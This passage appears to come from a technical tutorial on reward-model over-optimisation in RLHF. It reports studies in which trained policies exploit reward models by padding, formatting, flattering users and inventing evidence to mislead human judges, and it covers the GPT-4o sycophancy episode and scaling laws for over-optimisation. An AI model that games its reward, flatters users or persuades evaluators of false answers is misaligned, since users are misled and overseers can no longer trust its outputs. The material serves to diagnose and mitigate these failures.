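| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| StackExchange | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than longer answers. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, but the share was still only 15%. StackExchange answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain less reward by making them longer.

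The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards nothing except closeness to a target length $L$:

$$r(y) = 1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|.$$

The length formula gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, and 0.5 if it has 78 tokens. When judges compared policies with the SFT model, those trained with the length formula won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on StackExchange and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

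The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave even longer texts on WebGPT and RLCD, yet these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from reaching the target by repeating itself, so it had to add useful detail. Without the penalty, the policy trained on the length formula won only 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

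Length was much more strongly associated with the reward models' scores than with the human preferences in the data. The longer answer had won in 56% of WebGPT pairs, but among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to a small number of easy pairs. The reward models' predictions had low confidence on most of the data, and their confident predictions, whether right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer.

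One remedy is to balance the data by removing pairs until, at every difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. This worked well on StackExchange, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's, and beat the standard PPO policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy became worse.

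Another remedy adds artificial pairs in which a real answer to the prompt beats an answer to some other prompt. This teaches the reward model to check whether an answer is relevant. It cut the correlation between reward and length to 0.35–0.43 without lowering accuracy. The resulting policy beat the standard policy 58% of the time on StackExchange but only 44% on RLCD. Subtracting a length penalty from the score did worse still, since the policy then failed to improve its reward on two of the three datasets.

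Verhoeven and colleagues show that policies still exploit reward models trained on newer datasets. A team should test several remedies on its own data.

### Formatting

Headings, bold type and bullet points can raise a response's score, just as length can. Verhoeven and colleagues cite a 2025 study of lists and emojis among work showing that reward models give too much weight to appearance. In their own analysis of Community Alignment, formatting recurred both in pairs that the reward models got right and in pairs they got wrong. References were especially common in pairs that the models still got wrong after training on them. This suggests that formatting still affects reward models, but the analysis doesn't measure how much a policy gains from it.

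A team can measure how much formatting affects its own reward model's scores by removing the formatting from a few hundred answers, leaving the words unchanged, and scoring both versions. If the formatted version scores 0.8 higher on average, the reward model in effect predicts that about 69% of judges would prefer it. The team can then ask judges to compare the two versions. If only 55% prefer the formatted one, the gap should have been 0.2, and the other 0.6 is an error that the policy can exploit.

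Adding these pairs to the training data, with the judges' votes as soft labels, can also help fix the problem by training the reward model on how much formatting is worth when nothing else differs. The pairs should cover different kinds of request, because a list helps more in a recipe than in a letter of condolence. Correcting the scores afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of forum votes, takes fewer resources but applies the same correction to every request.

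### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted the human choice from the results. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped an answer win, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

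The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction in 95% of cases. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored highest, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored above it 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had chosen each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts using another reward model. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so part of the error came from the human judges.

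During reinforcement learning against this reward model, the policy gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But with best-of-N selection from an earlier model, using the same reward model, the responses repeated fewer of users' mistakes and changed fewer answers to suit them.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) object in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is often the right response, since a user's claim may be true. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. About 92% of the time, the model matched human graders on whether an answer agreed inappropriately. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the one that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

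| User's claim | Anthropic helpfulness | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human judges do not generally prefer flattery, and that much of their preference for agreement is justified. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where visitors rewarded agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral question.

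A weak preference in the data can have a strong effect on the policy. The longer answer won only 56% of WebGPT pairs, yet length accounted for nearly all of the gain of the policy trained on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general. However, Verhoeven and colleagues found that sycophancy features explained little of their reward models' predictions.

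Some of the sycophancy is present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the SFT versions scored at least 92% as high as the same models did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These models were trained with DPO or a similar method, so the study is weak evidence about a policy trained for long against a separate reward model. Much of their SFT data also came from language models that had already gone through preference training.

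The instructions given to an AI judge can also lead a model to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement. They then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama on scores from judges whose instructions either emphasised these values or played them down. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised the values. When the values were drawn at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

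Sharma and colleagues reduced sycophancy without any new training. Before the reward model scored the answers, they added a short exchange to the start of the conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-N gave less sycophantic answers with this exchange than without it, but the remedy was only partial. When a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have done so about 25% of the time, because some misconceptions had no truthful answer to pick. With the added exchange, the reward model's rate was much closer to 75% than to 25%.

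Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend changing the data instead. They suggest that developers recruit more representative judges, check the balance separately for valid and invalid claims, and give more weight to pairs in which a correction won.

### Persuasive wrong answers

A policy can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions with known answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers and had three minutes per question. In the other task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each.

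For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they used an automatic check that gave a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because they had seen judges rely on a few simple tests of their own. Only the reading results are therefore about learned reward models.

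| Reward in training | Rise in judges' approval | Judges' error rate before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simple tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The policies hardly became more accurate. With the first reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the judges accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The reading policies learned to invent evidence or choose it selectively, and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that judges usually look for.

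Giving judges more time to label the training data may not prevent the policy from misleading people. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, yet the policy trained on it still misled later judges. However, those later judges had only three minutes and might have made fewer mistakes with more time.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from the policy's internal activations. Their method had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on this policy. They call for research on helping judges evaluate difficult answers. Until then, a developer can use automatic checks where they exist and pay experts to verify claims where they don't. The figures come from small models from 2023 and shouldn't be applied directly to current ones.

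### Signs in samples and logs

| Exploit | In the logs | In the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | average length rises with the score, and the score hardly rises within a length band | restated questions, repeated points, long summaries |
| Formatting | more headings, lists and bold type per answer | a one-sentence fact split into bullet points |
| Agreement | accuracy falls when the user suggests a wrong answer | praise for weak work, apologies for correct answers |
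| Persuasion | judges' approval rises but accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't | invented quotations, one-sided evidence, code that is hard to follow |
| Unfamiliar text | scores higher than any on the held-out pairs | repeated phrases, near-identical answers to different prompts |

Every sign of exploitation needs to be compared with the SFT model's answers to the same prompts, since the SFT model may already have the habit. The highest-scoring answers are the most useful to read, because training pushes the policy towards them.

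The team can also test whether the reward model favours agreement with the user before any policy exists. It writes two versions of a prompt, one where the user believes claim A and one where the user believes claim B. It then scores the same two answers, one supporting each claim, under both versions and compares the gaps between their scores. If the answer supporting A leads by 1.5 points when the user believes A but by only 0.3 when the user believes B, the user's opinion has changed the gap by 1.2 points, though on a question of fact it should not change the gap at all.

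Reading samples is least useful for detecting persuasion, because the samples may mislead the reader too. Only questions with known answers, or a check by someone with better information, can reveal that a sample is misleading.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

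OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the fullest account of how an update made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

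The post gives no weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, while user ratings score it 0.8 higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.37 lower overall. If the split changes to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favour it, although neither signal has changed.

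Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a trial based on their ratings will favour a flattering model just as the training did, so it isn't an independent check.

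The account establishes that OpenAI added a reward based on user ratings, that the updated model was more sycophantic and that the company withdrew it, but not that the ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. It reports no experiment that removed one change at a time to separate their effects. It also doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward, so it is unclear whether it used a reward model of the kind described here. OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less cautious and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

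Memory may also have contributed to the April update's sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in tests of 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This makes memory a more plausible part of the explanation, but the tests didn't reproduce the April update, so they don't separate the effect of memory from that of the ratings.

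## Measuring over-optimisation and its dependence on data size

Reading samples can show that a policy exploits its reward model, but not how far the policy can be optimised against that model before true quality falls. Measuring this requires judging quality at many points in training and for many reward models, and the differences between neighbouring points are small. Human judges would cost too much, so researchers often replace them with a large reward model, which they call the gold model.

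### The gold-model design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design at OpenAI. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The starting policy generated pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept 10% for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against a proxy alone, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with both that proxy and the gold model.

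One prompt in the study is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. With 30,000 answers, it picked a pothole, which it scored 0.95 and the gold model scored 0.55. Because results for single prompts vary erratically, the researchers averaged over many prompts. They also shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

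The gold model can only stand in for human judgement if it is much larger than the proxy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a small model imitating a large one resembles a large model imitating human judgement, which is more complex than the large model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives the same reason for using a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

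Gao and colleagues' design leaves out the errors of human judges. The labels always matched the gold scores, so the over-optimisation they measured came entirely from the proxy's failure to learn the gold model's preferences. In practice, labels also differ from what people really want, and the researchers call leaving this out the main limitation of their work. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so the gold score would have missed the damage from any errors they shared.

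Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured over-optimisation without a gold model. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, then optimised the policy against one model and scored it with the other. According to Lambert, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. This method uses real human choices, but it can't detect a bias that both halves of the data contain.

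### How far best-of-N moves from the starting model

Researchers usually plot quality against the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, a formula gives the divergence without any sampling:

$$\mathrm{KL}_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The formula follows from the ranks of the answers. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ answers, $u$ has density $N u^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ answers must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected answers, $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ for the best of $N$ is $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

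Best-of-16 therefore costs 1.84 nats and best-of-8,192 costs 8.01. Once $N$ is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a model can give just two answers, each half the time, and the reward model scores the first higher. However large $N$ is, selection can at most give the first answer every time, which has a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula keeps growing with $N$ because it assumes that every new sample is a different answer.

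The formula is close to exact when $N^2$ times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. Answers of several hundred tokens usually meet this condition, because any particular text of that length is extremely improbable. The formula can greatly overestimate how far the policy has moved on short factual questions, because one-word answers don't meet the condition.

### The fitted curves

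Gao and colleagues write their curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so $d$ behaves more like an ordinary distance. For best-of-N, the gold score was

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it was

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

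$R$ is the average gold score, shifted so that the starting policy scores zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation later reduces it. Both are fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum score. The table shows an invented example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$.

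| Answers to choose from | Divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 1.23 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

The first 16 answers bring 79% of the highest gain, and reaching the peak takes almost 90 times as many answers. Past the peak, quality falls slowly at first, so choosing an $N$ several times too large does little harm in this example.

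The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so the peak's position is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from about 20 nats to 106 and raises the highest gold score from 1.8 to 3.1. The formula can't be right at the start of training, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this fault, but those versions either predicted later results less well or needed an extra coefficient.

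The best-of-N formula has the stronger evidence. The researchers chose it using results up to $N=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold scores well up to $N=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in line with $d$.

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same quality. Lambert puts the difference at about tenfold in *Lecture 9*. A divergence of 8 nats therefore means heavy selection in best-of-N but may be an early stage of PPO. Gao and colleagues explain in *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, an online discussion of their paper, that they chose this measure mostly because earlier work had used it. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score, though PPO eventually reached a higher gold score.

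### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy don't necessarily make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. If the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 0.5, the gold score rises on average by $1/(1+0.5)$, or two thirds of a point, for each point of proxy score. Stronger selection on the proxy then always raises the average gold score, though by less than it raises the average proxy score.

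Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall, so something in this simple model must be wrong. They think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike the proxy's training data, and the proxy's errors are larger on such answers. Another possibility is that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses best-of-N when true quality has fixed limits and the errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the selected answer's true quality slowly approaches the maximum as N grows. With exponentially distributed large errors, it settles between the average for unselected answers and the maximum. If large errors are more common still, it eventually returns to that average, because the selected answer nearly always has a huge error.

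### The size of the reward model and the policy

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the training data at 90,000 comparisons and the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every proxy and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew, so larger proxies improved the gold score by delaying over-optimisation.

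The researchers compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also warn that more capable policies might one day manipulate a reward model deliberately, which could break these patterns.

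### What the KL penalty did

None of the reinforcement learning runs so far used a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried several penalty strengths with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so it affected quality in the same way as ending training early.

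In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. Lambert's textbook, by contrast, states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds, a team that regularly tests its checkpoints against an independent measure could do without the penalty, but a team that trains for a fixed number of steps would still need it to limit over-optimisation.

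### Very small datasets

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a validation loss close to 0.693, the loss from guessing, and optimising against them barely raised the gold score. Above that number, more data improved all of them, and the larger proxies usually improved faster. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons before they began to improve, but this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, so it may be a peculiarity of the experiment.

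The researchers also checked whether the small datasets had given the network too few updates. Training for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while one epoch on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The extra epochs did not change the gold score. They may have done no harm because the labels contained no noise for the network to memorise.

The threshold of 2,000 comes from GPT-3 models and may differ for other models. Today's reward models usually start from instruction-tuned models, which have already learned a good deal about what makes an answer useful. Gao and colleagues also found no simple formula for how their coefficients changed with the amount of data, and a later study has tried to find one.

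### The 2026 law for data and divergence

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the highest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence budget, the largest divergence from the starting model that the policy may have. If $K$ is the smaller of the two, the policy can gain by moving further. If $\log M$ is smaller, the data are the limit, and moving further brings nothing more.

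Optimising a policy can be compared to picking the best of $N$ random draws. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 and the best of 10,000 is 3.85. For large $N$, the gain grows like $\sqrt{2\log N}$. The divergence budget limits how many answers the policy can in effect choose among. The comparisons also limit this number, because an informed choice is possible only among answers whose quality the comparisons help to estimate.

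In the proof, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The gain $\Delta$ is the average reward of the chosen answer minus $\mu$.

**The limit from divergence.** The starting policy chooses without knowledge of the rewards, so the rewards of its answers have the same normal distribution. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity $f$ under a new policy is at most the divergence plus $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{f}]$ under the old one. Setting $f$ to $t$ times the reward above the mean, for any positive number $t$, gives

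$$t\Delta \le K + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest, $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, leaves $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

**The limit from data.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is still $\mu$. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of the suitable answers that were compared. By the same kind of calculation, this gains at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

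Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the effective limit. Noisy labels don't change the proof, because they contain no more information than exact ones.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the limit by spending the $M$ comparisons on every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals their complete ranking. The policy chooses among far fewer answers than $2M$, but the logarithm of a square root is half the original logarithm, so the gain falls by a factor of only about $\sqrt2$. The factor is larger when few answers suit each prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1%, the upper limit is about twice what this method guarantees for large datasets.

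### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The proxies were Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

For testing, the Qwen model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. They then fitted several formulas of the form $a+b\,f(M)$, with coefficients $a$ and $b$, to the peak scores of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in peak gold scores that a formula explains. About a third of the noisy labels differed from the gold model's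 actual preference.

| Proxy | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4 billion | exact, reweighted answers | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The last row uses an idealised form of reinforcement learning instead of best-of-N. The researchers weighted each of the 8,192 answers in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, and took the weighted average of their gold scores.

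The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they don't clearly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better.

The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. From 600 comparisons to 300,000, $\log M$ rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55. Halfway between these data sizes on a logarithmic scale, at about 13,400 comparisons, the square-root formula predicts 54% of the total improvement and the plain logarithm 50%. Telling them apart reliably would take much more precise measurements or a far wider range of data sizes.

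The gain itself may rise by more or less than 40%, depending on the fitted constant $a$. The theory's limit also depends on $p$, and rises by 84% over the same range if $p$ is 1%.

### What the experiment leaves open

The proof assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the dataset. Every test prompt and answer in the experiment was new, so a proxy that worked as the proof assumes would have gained nothing. The real proxies succeeded because neural networks apply what they learn from some answers to others. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough stand-in for this ability, but they don't measure it. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence that gains grow very slowly with data than it is for the proposed explanation. Because real reward models can generalise to new answers, the theoretical limit isn't a hard limit on them.

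The law also predicts that quality levels off as selection gets stronger, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward, so its average score for the chosen answers is correct and stronger selection never lowers quality. The law describes how high quality can peak, but not how it declines afterwards.

In this experiment, datasets with more comparisons always covered more prompts too, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. The smallest dataset came from two prompts and trained the proxy with a single update, while the largest covered all 1,000 prompts. Many human datasets have one pair per prompt, so 300,000 human comparisons could cover 300 times as many prompts as the largest dataset here.

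The labels came from a model, and no policy was trained. Reweighting 8,192 answers can't produce an answer that the starting model didn't write, and its divergence can't exceed $\log 8{,}192$, about 9 nats. PPO can move much further, into the kind of text where Gao and colleagues found the steepest falls. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and policy training next.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with DPO on freshly written pairs of stories, using language models as reward models to choose the better story in each pair. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit users' votes. Some reward models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, while others chose immediately. The reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but policies trained with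 the non-reasoning models reached a better peak in seven of eight matched settings.

In one run with a reasoning model, the policy's gold rating, on a chess-style scale, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by the last step. A team therefore can't use validation accuracy alone to decide how long to train. The ranking of the two kinds also depends on the gold model, since a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

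### Matching optimisation to the data

The 2026 law suggests that the best divergence budget grows with $\log M$, so doubling the number of comparisons would add 0.69 nats, which for best-of-N means roughly doubling N. If a team with 50,000 comparisons gets its best results at $N=64$, it could try $N=128$ once it has 100,000 of the same kind. It should expect only a small gain, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 3%. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak, not its position, so this rule is only a reasonable starting point for a test.

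The law can't give a team its first value of N, because $p$ is unknown, so the team has to find the peak by measurement. With 50,000 comparisons, the law would suggest a budget of 10.8 nats (about 136,000 answers) if $p$ were 1, and 6.2 nats (about 1,360 answers) if $p$ were 0.01. To find the peak, the team can generate 256 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, use the reward model to pick the best of the first 4, 16, 64 and all 256, and ask judges to compare each pick with an ordinary answer. The right N is the smallest one beyond which the judges' approval stops rising.

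If the peak comes early, a larger reward model or more varied comparisons should delay it, but more epochs on a small dataset probably won't. A validation loss barely below 0.693 is a sign that the reward model isn't ready for any optimisation.

A team training with PPO can't rely on the divergence at which best-of-N peaked, because PPO diverges much further for a similar gain. The rise in the reward model's score is a better guide. If judges' approval in the best-of-N test stopped improving when the score had risen by 1.5 points, the team should save checkpoints more often and have people judge them once the score in the PPO run has risen by about that much. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO reached a higher gold score than best-of-N, so the team shouldn't automatically stop training at that point.

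## Limiting exploitation during training

A remedy for padding or flattery corrects one known error, while four more general measures limit the damage from undiscovered errors: keeping the policy near its starting model, combining several reward models, reshaping the score, and retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons.

### Staying near the starting model

The KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far the policy moves from the starting model, and Gao and colleagues found that they had the same effect on true quality. The penalty requires only a frozen copy of the starting model, and early stopping requires only regular tests of quality. However, both methods limit every change to the policy, including improvements.

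In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) optimised policies against small reward models trained with 25% of the labels flipped, and measured true quality with a larger gold model. With one reward model and PPO, only a KL coefficient of 0.2 stopped the gold score from eventually falling, but it significantly reduced performance.

Limiting divergence may also fail to protect quality at all. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true quality plus an error and show that the outcome depends on how rare very large errors are. It matters whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

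Suppose a policy behaves almost exactly like its starting model, but with probability $c/t$ it gives an answer that scores above $t$. If the starting model's average score is zero, the policy's average is roughly $c$ or more. The divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)},$$

where $P(r>t)$ is the starting model's chance of giving such an answer. Take $c=10$ and a heavy tail in which this chance is $1/t^3$. At a threshold of 1,000, the policy gives an extreme answer 1% of the time and has a divergence of 0.15 nats. At a threshold of 100,000, it does so 0.01% of the time and the divergence is only 0.002 nats. The average score is at least as high as before, yet 9,999 answers in 10,000 are no better than the starting model's. With a light tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, the divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold, so a KL penalty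 would discourage the policy.

The proof shows that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. PPO learns only from answers that the policy writes. In the example, an answer above the first threshold has a starting probability of one in a billion, so it would probably never appear in a run of 256,000 episodes, the number used for InstructGPT. Training could still reach it through smaller steps, each with a slightly higher score.

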